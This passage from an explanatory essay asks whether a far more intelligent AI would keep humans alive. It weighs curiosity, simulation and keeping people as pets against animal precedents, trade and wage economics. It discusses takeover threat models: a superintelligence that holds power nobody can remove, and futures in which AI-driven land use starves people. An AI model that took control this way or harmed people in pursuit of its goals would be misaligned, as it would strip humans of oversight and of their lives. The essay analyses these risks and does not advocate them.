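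People might also choose the river very often, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Nobody has properly measured how much people's answers to these requests would vary. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The sameness also depends partly on how people ask. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models several versions of the request for a metaphor, on twelve topics. The best version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the combined answers then varied along about 120 dimensions of meaning, up from 44. But rewording the request did not increase the number of distinct ideas the researchers could count.

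*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a superintelligence wanting variety could design minds more diverse than humans. Having many minds would not be enough, since rival companies have built dozens of models that often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that the models share training data or learned partly from text written by other models. A designer who wanted variety could avoid both.

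### Learning from copies of copies

A mind that learned only from its own output could gradually lose the variety it started with. This is called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain that rare things disappear first. Suppose that one story in a thousand is in an unusual style, and a model learns from a sample of a thousand stories. There is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that the sample contains no such story. The style is then missing from what that model learns, and from what any model trained on its output learns. If this continues for long enough with samples of the same size, only one kind of story remains.

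Shumailov and colleagues tried this with a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They trained a second model on text generated by the first, a third on text generated by the second, and so on. The later models made more errors. They also produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced. When each new model was also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

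Keeping all the original data works better still. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got worse when each one's stories replaced the previous collection, but not when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Even with the old pictures kept in the collection, models that generated pictures of faces lost some variety and no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

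Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a simpler kind of model mathematically. Suppose each generation alone would add one unit of squared error. If new data replace the old, the total error after *n* generations is *n*. If the data accumulate, generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the collection, so it adds only about 1/*i*² units of squared error. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below about 1.64 however many generations there are.

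GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories used by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Having that fixed collection to return to prevented collapse, and humans did not need to have written it, although both models had learned from human writing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to keep adding new real data. A mind that wanted to imitate people as they changed would need living people to supply that data, but one that only wanted to avoid forgetting what people had been like could keep the old data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone, even when the real data are kept. A more intelligent mind could avoid this by using only the real data.

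### Learning without human examples

Models trained on their own output collapse when nothing external corrects them. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output, but the rules of Go determined who won each game. Researchers have since tried similar methods outside board games.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model invent small programming puzzles and then solve them. In some puzzles, the model was given a program and its input and had to work out the output. In others, it was given the program and the output and had to find a possible input. The computer checked each answer by running the program. The model earned a reward for each puzzle it invented, equal to the rate at which it failed to solve it, but earned nothing if it always failed. A puzzle it solved in two attempts out of ten, for example, earned 0.8. Like Schmidhuber's curious learner, the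 model therefore did best by looking for things it could almost do.

The resulting model scored an average of 1.8 points higher on tests of coding and mathematics than the best earlier models trained by a similar method, which had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Two versions improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics although they had practised only on programming. However, Zhao and colleagues started with models that had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so "Zero" refers only to the last stage of training.

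David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, expects learning from experience to become far more important than human data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more and tested them with a proof checker, though it also contains a pre-trained language model, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes. Silver and Sutton think imitating people can hold an AI back. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed experiments to learn better.

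The mathematical results of 2026 also came from models that had learned from human mathematics. These systems show that a machine can go well beyond the human examples it starts with when something outside it can check its answers, but they are not evidence that a machine could develop anything like human culture without such examples.

### Who would judge the art

The evidence that AI models produce similar work applies least well to a superintelligence. It comes from particular models trained in similar ways, and a superintelligence that wanted variety could notice its own repetitions and change how it worked. The evidence on model collapse applies better, because any learner that studies only samples of its own work loses rare styles, however intelligent it is. But a superintelligence could prevent this loss by keeping our libraries, which take up very little space.

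Learning without human examples is harder to extend to art, because nothing checks a play the way a computer checks a proof. A greater mind could judge its plays by its own taste, without us. If it wanted to please human audiences, though, it would need people to tell it what they enjoyed, at least until it could predict their reactions, and it would have to keep asking as tastes changed. Silver and Sutton similarly mention that an AI could learn to make better cakes from people who report whether a cake was tasty.

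An AI that tested its plays on people would need only a sample of them, as with checking a simulation, but it would have to let them interact. Salganik and colleagues found that people who could see each other's choices produced different hits from people who chose alone, so the AI would learn little from isolated people about what a human society would enjoy.

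## Whether interest or amusement would keep living people, and keep them well

Even if a far more intelligent civilisation finds us interesting and can't get everything it wants from our libraries, the people now alive might not survive, because other things can satisfy that interest. The table lists six, ordered from those that would preserve the least about us to those that would preserve the most.

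| What the greater mind keeps | Interests this would satisfy | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A stored record | What people have done and made so far | How people would react to anything new |
| A coarse simulation | How crowds, markets and governments usually behave | Particular people, and rare events that one person starts |
| A detailed simulation | How individuals respond, and how history might have gone | Our actual future, if societies are chaotic |
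| A few captive people | How human bodies and minds work, and whether its simulations are accurate | A large society going about its ordinary life |
| An altered breed | Whatever the keeper bred for | People as they used to be |
| An undisturbed civilisation | Our actual future, and ideas formed without the keeper | Experiments and conversation |

Most people would stay alive and in charge of their own lives only if a more intelligent mind left human civilisation undisturbed. It would have a reason to do that only if it wanted to see our actual future, or wanted us to be independent.

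The record could take forms other than files. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions an AI that preserves our brains "in amber", and one that occasionally runs emulations, which are working copies of human minds on a computer. Either could satisfy an AI that liked to keep its history, without leaving anyone free to live a normal life.

The number of captives could be very small. If *N* people have children in each generation, the population loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety each time. With 50 parents, 37 per cent of the variety would remain after a hundred generations, and with 500 parents about 90 per cent. A keeper that wanted the human species to continue, as a zoo wants its tigers to, could therefore manage with about 500 parents, or roughly one for every 16 million people now alive.

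A civilisation interested in whole societies would need more people, but they would not have to be us. A reader who replied to Dekan's essay *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a false sky, as in the film *The Truman Show*, and think that nobody is interfering with them. The civilisation could run the same century many times and compare the results, which it could not do by leaving the original Earth undisturbed.

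### People inside a simulation

Dekan took his worry about conscious people inside a detailed simulation from Iain M. Banks, who calls it the Simming Problem in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). A reader copied out the passage in the forum thread *Relevant excerpt from Ian Banks new Culture novel, The Hydrogen Sonata*. Advanced societies in the novel simulate the consequences of every large decision before they take it. Usually a good set of equations is enough to predict how a ruling clique or an entire civilisation will react, but sometimes they can get a useful answer only by modelling individuals with personalities of their own. These simulated individuals have to hope, suffer and love as real ones do in order to behave convincingly like them. Most people in the novel conclude that the simulated individuals have the same right to life as anyone else, and that switching off the simulation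 would therefore be genocide.

A few of Banks's societies create whole worlds and delete them when they have finished, sometimes for fun. Others see nothing wrong with deletion as long as it is instant and comes without warning. Most either avoid creating such people or decide at the start to keep the simulation running indefinitely.

If Banks is right, curiosity about humans could produce far more human lives than there are today. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, named after Nick Bostrom's word for harm inside a mind's own computations, points out that a mind could model each person many times. If it ran a thousand versions of each of eight billion people, it would create eight trillion. Whether their lives were good would depend on what the mind was studying, since a mind studying epidemics, for example, would make many of them ill.

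Accurate prediction may not require this. Arbital suggests that an efficient model could track how likely a person is to have each of many possible traits, without working through one definite person. An insurer similarly predicts how many drivers will crash without imagining any particular driver. But a model that leaves out some parts of a mind may still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious. Its suffering could matter even if it did not feel exactly what the original person felt and was not the same person.

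It would be hard to check whether a model of a human was itself a person. Bostrom, in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, notes that we have no clear and generally accepted criteria for when a system has experiences. Arbital describes a more modest test, which would return either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". Always returning "don't know" would be safe but useless, so a good test would have to classify some complicated programs, including decent models of people, as definitely not people. A mind that simulated our opinions on what counts as a person could also create the people it was trying to avoid creating. One commenter replied that even a rough idea of our views would be enough to avoid the worst cases. That seems right to me, but only for a mind that wants to avoid them.

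Simulated people could do little to make a greater mind want to keep them well. A reader in the thread about Banks observed that treating your equals decently encourages cooperation and avoids revenge, but that simulated people can neither offer cooperation nor threaten revenge. Somebody answered that cruelty to simulations might make a person crueller to everyone else, but this is a guess about human habits, and a greater mind may not form habits the same way. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that we would owe extra duties to minds we had made, much as parents do to their children. By the same reasoning, a greater mind would owe extra duties to its simulated humans. This argument would carry weight only with a mind that already accepted moral duties, not one that was merely curious.

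### Chimpanzees, mice and gorillas

Humans are the only far more intelligent species whose treatment of others we can observe. In Musk's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel remarked that humans try to understand the universe but don't spread chimpanzees through it. Musk cited the protected zones we have made for chimpanzees and our choice not to exterminate them, although we could. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, and Musk said he thought that Grok, with the right values, would care about expanding human civilisation.

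Our record with chimpanzees is less reassuring than the protected zones suggest. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes every great ape species except humans as endangered or critically endangered. Hardly anybody wants chimpanzees to die out, but people hunt them for meat, catch their infants for sale and clear their forests. The protected zones limit this where someone enforces them.

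Scientific interest kept hundreds of chimpanzees alive in American laboratories, where researchers infected some of them with hepatitis. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found that most biomedical research on chimpanzees had become unnecessary, largely because researchers had other methods. The National Institutes of Health, the government agency that funded much of the work, announced in 2013 that it would retire most of its chimpanzees, and in 2015 that it would retire the rest. That year the Fish and Wildlife Service also gave captive chimpanzees the full protection of the Endangered Species Act, so invasive research on them now required a permit.

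Scientific interest had put the chimpanzees in cages, but substitutes removed most of the scientific reason for keeping them. They survived because a law Congress passed in 2000 created a system of sanctuaries for retired research chimpanzees and forbade killing them for convenience. Sympathy, backed by the law, got most of the chimpanzees out of their cages. It also helped end the research, since senators had asked for the committee's study after campaigners objected to a plan to send semi-retired chimpanzees back into laboratories.

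Scientific interest has made the laboratory mouse very secure as a kind of animal, but researchers normally kill each mouse when its experiment is over. British researchers carried out about 2.7 million procedures on living animals in 2023, according to the Home Office, and most of the animals were mice. About half of the procedures were only for breeding genetically altered animals. Researchers find these altered strains more useful than wild mice. If a greater mind wanted to test ideas about minds in general, humans would be in the position of the wild mice, less useful to it than minds altered for the purpose.

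Mountain gorillas are the best example of interest helping to keep animals alive and well. Counts in the Virunga mountains of central Africa rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to just over 600 by 2016, while most other gorilla populations fell. Tourists want to see the animals alive, in their own forest and behaving naturally, which is close to what is good for the gorillas. Rwanda has charged foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with them, which helps to pay for guards, and vets treat gorillas that get caught in snares. But the money depends on continuing demand, and conservationists were protecting these gorillas before many tourists came. For interest to protect people in the same way, a greater mind would have to want to see us living naturally in our own surroundings, and not be satisfied with a convincing artificial habitat.

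### Horses and dogs

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many surplus animals to slaughter. The number of horses has since risen to between 6 and 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing or owning them. Enjoyment therefore replaced some of the lost demand for labour, but it supports only about a quarter of the earlier population, and the rise did not help the animals that had already been slaughtered.

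Dogs are the usual example of a species that did well by pleasing a more intelligent one. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* predicts that advanced AI will domesticate us as humans domesticated wolves, and that large differences in intelligence lead to submission and parasitism rather than annihilation. Hundreds of millions of dogs are alive today, compared with a few hundred thousand wolves. But the prediction leaves out what happened to the wolves that stayed wild, which people exterminated in Britain and in nearly all of the United States outside Alaska. The species' fate depended on whether it lived with people or competed with them for sheep.

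Breeders who liked large heads and flat faces produced bulldogs that often struggle to breathe, and vets deliver most bulldog puppies by caesarean section because the heads are too wide for the birth canal. The owners usually love their dogs and pay for their treatment, but the dogs have these problems because people bred them for their looks.

The same thing could happen quickly to people. Suppose a keeper lets only the most amusing tenth of each generation have children. Breeders estimate the change per generation by multiplying the parents' advantage over the average by the share of it that children inherit. For the top tenth, the advantage is about 1.75 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individuals differ). If children inherit 30 per cent of that, each generation moves by 0.525 standard deviations. If the inherited share and the variation among people stayed the same,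 then after ten generations, or roughly 250 years, the average person would be more amusing than all but about one in 13 million people at the start. The keeper would be fonder of these humans than of earlier ones, but few of them would be like us.

### Peoples left alone

Some governments deliberately leave whole societies undisturbed. Brazil stopped seeking contact with isolated Indigenous groups in 1987. Its agency for Indigenous peoples has more than a hundred reports of such groups and has confirmed about a quarter of them. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, where the islanders drive visitors away. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed there, and India did not punish them.

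These policies look a lot like the zoo hypothesis, but neither government keeps its distance so that it can later receive new ideas from the people it leaves alone, as Kuiper and Morris's aliens do. Brazil changed its policy because earlier contacts had repeatedly set off epidemics that killed large parts of a group, and because officials came to accept that people could refuse contact.

Curiosity has mostly worked against isolation. Indian officials and anthropologists regularly took coconuts and other gifts to North Sentinel Island until the government ended the trips in the 1990s. On a nearby island, tourists drove through the Jarawa people's reserve to look at them, and some threw food and got Jarawa women to dance. The law had to protect the Jarawa from people who found them fascinating. In Brazil, the law also has to hold back loggers and miners who want what is on isolated groups'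 land and have no interest in the groups themselves.

Leaving people alone can also harm them. Nobody on North Sentinel Island can call a doctor. The islanders' actions suggest that they accept this, but the adults who drive off the boats also decide for their children. A greater mind that respected our independence would have to decide whether to leave all of humanity alone, and might let us die of diseases it could easily cure.

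### How far the comparison holds

In some ways the comparison is too optimistic as a forecast for humans. We share facial expressions and a way of caring for infants with chimpanzees and dogs, among other things, and this helps us feel sorry for them. The rest of us share even more with the people of North Sentinel Island. A greater mind might feel no such sympathy for us. Animals also benefit from human disagreement, because campaigners can oppose laboratories and a parliament can side with the campaigners. If one mind controlled everything, nobody could challenge it in this way. And people kept horses for thousands of years partly because they couldn't build anything better, whereas a greater mind might build something better than us very quickly.

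In other ways, the comparison with animals is too harsh. People, unlike mice, can explain what hurts and offer to answer questions, so a mind that wanted to know what we think could often just ask. Much of the harm we do to wild animals comes from our need for food and farmland, and a civilisation with the resources of many stars might not be short of either. Conitzer also notes, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, that humans and ants are both products of evolution, while AI is our own creation. The people who build an AI therefore have at least a chance to influence what it values, which ants never had with humans.

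The evidence is also weaker than the number of cases suggests, because humans are the keepers in all of them. We can learn a lot from mice, horses and gorillas about how human interest works, but much less about a mind that evolution did not shape. The cases do refute the idea that interest alone protects whatever is interesting, since one clear counterexample is enough. But the gorillas show that interest can help when the keeper wants a creature to live freely in its own surroundings.

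### Being kept as pets

Marvin Minsky is supposed to have said in 1970 that once computers got control, we might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023) starts from this remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* and argues that even a kind owner would make us unfree.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without having to take your interests into account, even if they never do. A dog that is free to roam the house is still at its owner's mercy. A government can interfere with its citizens without dominating them, but only if they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, remove it. Nobody could remove a superintelligence. He therefore expects us to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to the people who feed them, and to plan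 in fear that it will change its mind.

One reply is that we might build an AI that was certain never to want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this pushes our ideas about freedom to their limits, but argues that the AI could still harm us if it wanted to. He thinks we would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

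I think Sparrow is right that pets are not free, but his argument applies to nearly every future that contains a superintelligence. The people of North Sentinel Island also live as they like only because a far stronger power lets them, and nobody would call them pets. His test therefore can't distinguish people who are left alone from people who are kept as pets. The more practical difference is that an owner uses its power every day to decide what the pet eats, where it sleeps and whether it breeds. Many people would also prefer a comfortable life without Pettit's kind of freedom to no life at all, and Sparrow's argument doesn't show that they would be wrong.

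Elon Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the closest thing to a good future is probably the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where immensely powerful machines look after people who live in comfort. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls the Culture fairly dystopian, because nearly all the humans in it lead lives that make no difference to anything and eventually choose to die.

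Comfort would also depend on exactly what the owner enjoyed. Conitzer imagines humans whom ants have trained to protect them, and who get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters. These humans set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals next to ant colonies so they can rush to the ants' rescue. Occasionally an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it, and this saddens them. In another of his stories, humans guard ants across the whole galaxy but treat the anthill as sacred, so the ants can never live in any other way. A keeper that loved human life as it is now might likewise forbid changes we would have chosen.

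### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson considers how to behave if somebody is already keeping us for entertainment. He builds on Bostrom's argument that if our descendants become rich and run many simulations of people like us, simulated people could outnumber the originals, so we may be simulated ourselves. Hanson guesses at the simulators' reasons from why people make simulations now. He thinks some will be for research, but perhaps the vast majority will be for stories and games.

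His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest from the future. To save computing power, the simulation contains only the building and whatever the guest can see from it. If the guest gets bored and leaves, the other people at the party may cease to exist. A simulated person there needn't save for retirement, but one who wanted to go on living should make sure that the guest has a good time.

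Nobody knows that they are at such a party, so Hanson recommends whatever would help on average across the possible simulations. He advises people to be entertaining, take part in important events and keep those events going, since the simulation may stop soon after they end. He also suggests pleasing the famous, because visitors are likely to play famous people, living more for today, and caring less about others, many of whom may be crude fakes like film extras. He gives this advice "all else equal", and it matters more the more likely you think you are to be simulated.

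Hanson's reasoning is valid if the simulators want what he supposes, but nobody can check whether they do. When he posted the essay to a mailing list, Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in it and objected that everything depended on the simulators' desires (quoted in Hanson 2001, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*). Other readers proposed different desires. In his reply, Bostrom (2001) thought that simulators would often end a simulation when its inhabitants grew advanced enough to need far more computing. Robert Bradbury, quoted in another of Hanson's replies, wondered whether the simulators' purpose might be to see how many ways civilisations "can crash and burn".

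Simulators who like drama and simulators who want to save money would reward opposite behaviour. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she is simulated, and that making her world more eventful would lengthen her life by ten years if the simulators like drama but shorten it by ten years if they want to save money. If she considers the two motives equally likely, she expects to gain nothing. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that any simulators like drama, she expects to gain 0.1 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. She has to weigh that gain against the trouble the drama would cause her in the 90 per cent of cases where she isn't simulated.

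Bostrom told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who changed their life because of the idea would be "a mad loony". Mowshowitz gives a better reason for ignoring it. You and any simulated copies of you will tend to make the same choices, and those choices matter most in the unsimulated world, where they affect a real future. If everyone took Hanson's advice to care less about the future and about other people, the damage in that world could easily outweigh a few extra years in the simulated ones.

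Hanson's assumptions also suggest that amusement would protect very few people. His simulators save computing power by simulating in full detail only the people near the person they care about, and replacing the rest with statistics or recordings. A greater mind that kept living people for fun could similarly keep only the best performers. Becoming one of them might save you, but we couldn't all be more entertaining than most people.

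### Whether dull simulations end

Musk speculates that simulators switch off boring simulations. Only the most interesting ones would then survive, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, so the most interesting outcome is the most likely. He compared this to Darwinian selection and added that the simulators seem especially fond of irony, citing the names of several AI companies.

Selection of this kind would affect what survivors remember, but not what is about to happen to them. Suppose a coin toss in each of a million simulations decides whether the next century is eventful or dull. If the simulators switch off the dull ones at the end of that century, everyone who is left will remember an eventful one. But before the toss, each person had an even chance of a dull century followed by the end of their world, because the switching off came too late to affect the coin. Musk's conclusion would follow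 only if the simulators also did something beforehand, such as making extra copies of worlds where something exciting was about to happen.

Even if he were right, the interesting outcome might be terrible. Hanson lists funny, heroic, violent and pathetic among the qualities of a good story, and says that being a martyr might be good for you if it persuades other people to simulate you again. Mowshowitz asks whether anyone would have a good time if an AI optimised humanity to be as interesting to it as possible. Human audiences don't usually choose stories about healthy people who get on well, and the people in the story would have to live through whatever the audience chose instead.

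## What keeping humans would cost, and whether we could trade

A far more intelligent civilisation that found us dull might still keep us if we offered enough in trade to make up for what we used, or if we used so little land, energy and time that removing us would gain it almost nothing.

### Trade with a partner that is better at everything

Comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to the economist David Ricardo, can make trade worthwhile for a robot and a person, just as it does for the surgeon and her secretary. Suppose a greater mind wants batteries and rare orchids. In a day, one of its robots can make 100 batteries or find 50 orchids, while a person can make 1 battery or find 5 orchids. The robot is better at both jobs, but each orchid it finds means 2 batteries it doesn't make. The person gives up only a fifth of a battery for each orchid, so she has a comparative advantage in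 orchids.

If they agree to trade one battery for each orchid, she can spend the day searching and exchange five orchids for five batteries, when she could have made only one battery herself. The greater mind gives her five batteries, but finding those orchids itself would have meant making ten fewer. Each day she is four batteries better off and the mind is five better off. If its robots became ten times better at both jobs, finding an orchid would still mean making two fewer batteries, so the mind would gain just as much from trading with her.

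*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith on Noahpinion, applies this reasoning to human work. Suppose that in an hour, some computing power could produce $1,000 of value as an AI doctor or $2,000 as an AI engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It still makes sense to send the patient to the human and use the computing power for engineering, because together they produce $2,200. Smith argues that this would remain true however much computing power there was, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it. But he claims only that people *could* keep well-paid jobs, provided that something limits the number of AIs without also limiting the number of humans.

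### What a person needs to live

The orchid example leaves out the land needed to grow the person's food. Suppose that land could instead hold solar panels that power a fraction *f* of a robot, producing 100*f* batteries a day. The greater mind gains 5 batteries a day by trading with her, so it would gain more from the panels if *f* were above 5 per cent. It could bargain harder, but even if it took her orchids and gave her nothing, they would save it only 10 batteries a day. If *f* were above 10 per cent, it would therefore gain more from the panels whatever price it paid her.

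Better robots now make a difference. If they became ten times better at both jobs and used no more power, the same land would yield 1,000*f* batteries, and the two limits would fall to 0.5 and 1 per cent, even though her comparative advantage would be unchanged.

Real people need a lot of land by this standard. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and a solar farm of that size produces roughly 20 kilowatts, averaged over day and night. A human body runs on about 100 watts. A greater mind that could build a worker as capable and energy-efficient as a person could power about two hundred of them with a solar farm on one person's share of cropland.

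In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic but points out that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. The arithmetic therefore did not guarantee that owners would keep feeding horses once they had cars. It also did not make peaceful trade the most profitable choice for Europeans in the Americas, because the people living there did not necessarily produce more, from a European point of view, than their land was worth.

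Smith makes the same concession. Humans don't need computer chips, but they do need energy, and the owners of AI might bid up its price until other people could no longer afford food. He doubts this will happen for two reasons. Governments would probably step in, and chips may stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. The first reason holds only while people control their governments. The second could protect us for a long time, but a superintelligence would be better than we are at finding cheaper ways to make chips.

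Things could go badly for humans even if nobody wanted them dead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but by then they have no economic or political power, and most of them starve within a few years.

### Why we don't trade with ants

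Sceptics often dismiss trade with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is not because ants have nothing to offer. They could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops, and carrying glue to cracks that nobody can reach. We could not get most of this work by force, because all we could take from the ants is their dirt and the crumbs they were eating.

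Grace estimated what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day. That costs about $3 if they accept sugar, and she allowed $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ant colonies take weeks to strip a carcass, and one that stripped a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks would move about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour, so the ants would be worth hiring even to clean a floor, where they have less of an advantage than they would inside a pipe.

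Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. If we could just tell them that there would be a plate of honey in the garden once they had all left the kitchen, both sides would gain. An AI could talk to us, so this communication obstacle would not arise.

One reply is that ants couldn't carry out an agreement even if they had a language, because they can't think flexibly enough. A superintelligence might find that we can't either, at least for any agreement it cared about. But simple agreements need very little understanding. Macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and phones and give them back in exchange for food. People can understand much more complicated terms than that.

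Grace accepts a more serious reply, which is that ants can do many things we can't, whereas an AI may eventually do everything we can. She suggests that such an AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with us. Ants have an absolute advantage at working inside pipes, so they would be worth hiring even if we had time to spare. In trade with the AI, we would have only a comparative advantage, which is worth less and disappears if the AI can use the resources that sustain us to make more workers.

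Soares (2023) says in *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response to Grace, that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with us once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that worked without payment. As with the bees, we have good reason to expect a period of trade but no reason to expect it to last, though perhaps people would fill odd niches for a while after AI has become very powerful.

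### Wages when machines can do all the work

Economists have recently worked out what would happen to wages in such a world. The most general treatment is *We Won't be Missed* (2025) by Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic. It assumes that computers can eventually do any job, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument about ants.

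In Restrepo's model, a person's wage can't rise above

value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do the same work

If replacing an accountant for an hour would take computing power that could earn $40 elsewhere, nobody will pay her more than $40 for that hour. For work that computers also do, the wage settles at exactly this limit. Some work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, may still be done only by humans because using computers for it isn't worthwhile, but it pays less than the limit.

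The wage could still be good. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before such machines existed. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without the machines, work as they used to and produce more than they had been earning. A competitive economy would already have taken any such opportunity to raise output, so total wages can't have fallen.

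But the people in that zone would have to outbid the machines for the land and energy they need. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects machines to help increase the supply. In *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that growth could continue as Restrepo describes only if AI replaced scarce materials, space and energy as well as labour.

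Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, shows how scarce land can push wages down. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*L* is labour, including machines that can do any human job, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *m* while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by *m*⁻ᶜ. With *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would halve the wage, and a millionfold increase would cut it to a quarter.

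Better technology could make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

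In an economy where only people work, wages can't stay below what workers need to survive for long, because workers die and the shortage of survivors pushes wages back up. But if machines can do the same jobs, they replace the missing workers, and wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett points out that comparative advantage is compatible with this outcome. It ensures that there is some job a person could usefully do, but not that the job would pay enough to live on.

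Even in the hopeful case, a greater mind would have little economic reason to keep us. If many buyers competed for the orchids, the price would rise to 2 batteries each. The person would then earn 10 batteries a day, but the buyers would do equally well by sending their own robots. A single greater mind would have no competitors, so it could pay her less and keep more of the gain. Either way, she and the mind can share at most the 10 batteries a day that her work saves, and the more of them she gets, the less the mind would lose if she were gone.

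Restrepo's title makes the same point about the whole human race. He gives estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might eventually exist. By the higher estimate for brains, eight billion people together perform about 10²⁸ operations a second, so our share of the economy would be at most about one part in 10²⁶.

Some human work might escape these limits because customers want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose spectators partly value human struggle. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* warns that wages could keep a noticeable share of income because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's share dwindled. It concludes that wages' share will probably approach zero, but takes no view on whether wages will rise or fall in absolute terms. The spectators in these examples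 are human, and athletes would have something to sell a greater mind only if it shared their spectators' taste.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

If we couldn't earn our keep, we might still survive because it cost so little. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius. At Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The share that reaches us is therefore

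π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a two-billionth of its energy.

Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave us the sunlight that reaches Earth, because it is such a small share of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, has about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. That doesn't mean he will send $77 to anyone who asks. He wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit either, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy the same biscuit for less elsewhere.

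Arnault does spend money on things he cares about. His family pledged 200 million euros to help rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to make a narrower point, that being rich doesn't by itself make someone pay for a goal he doesn't have. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

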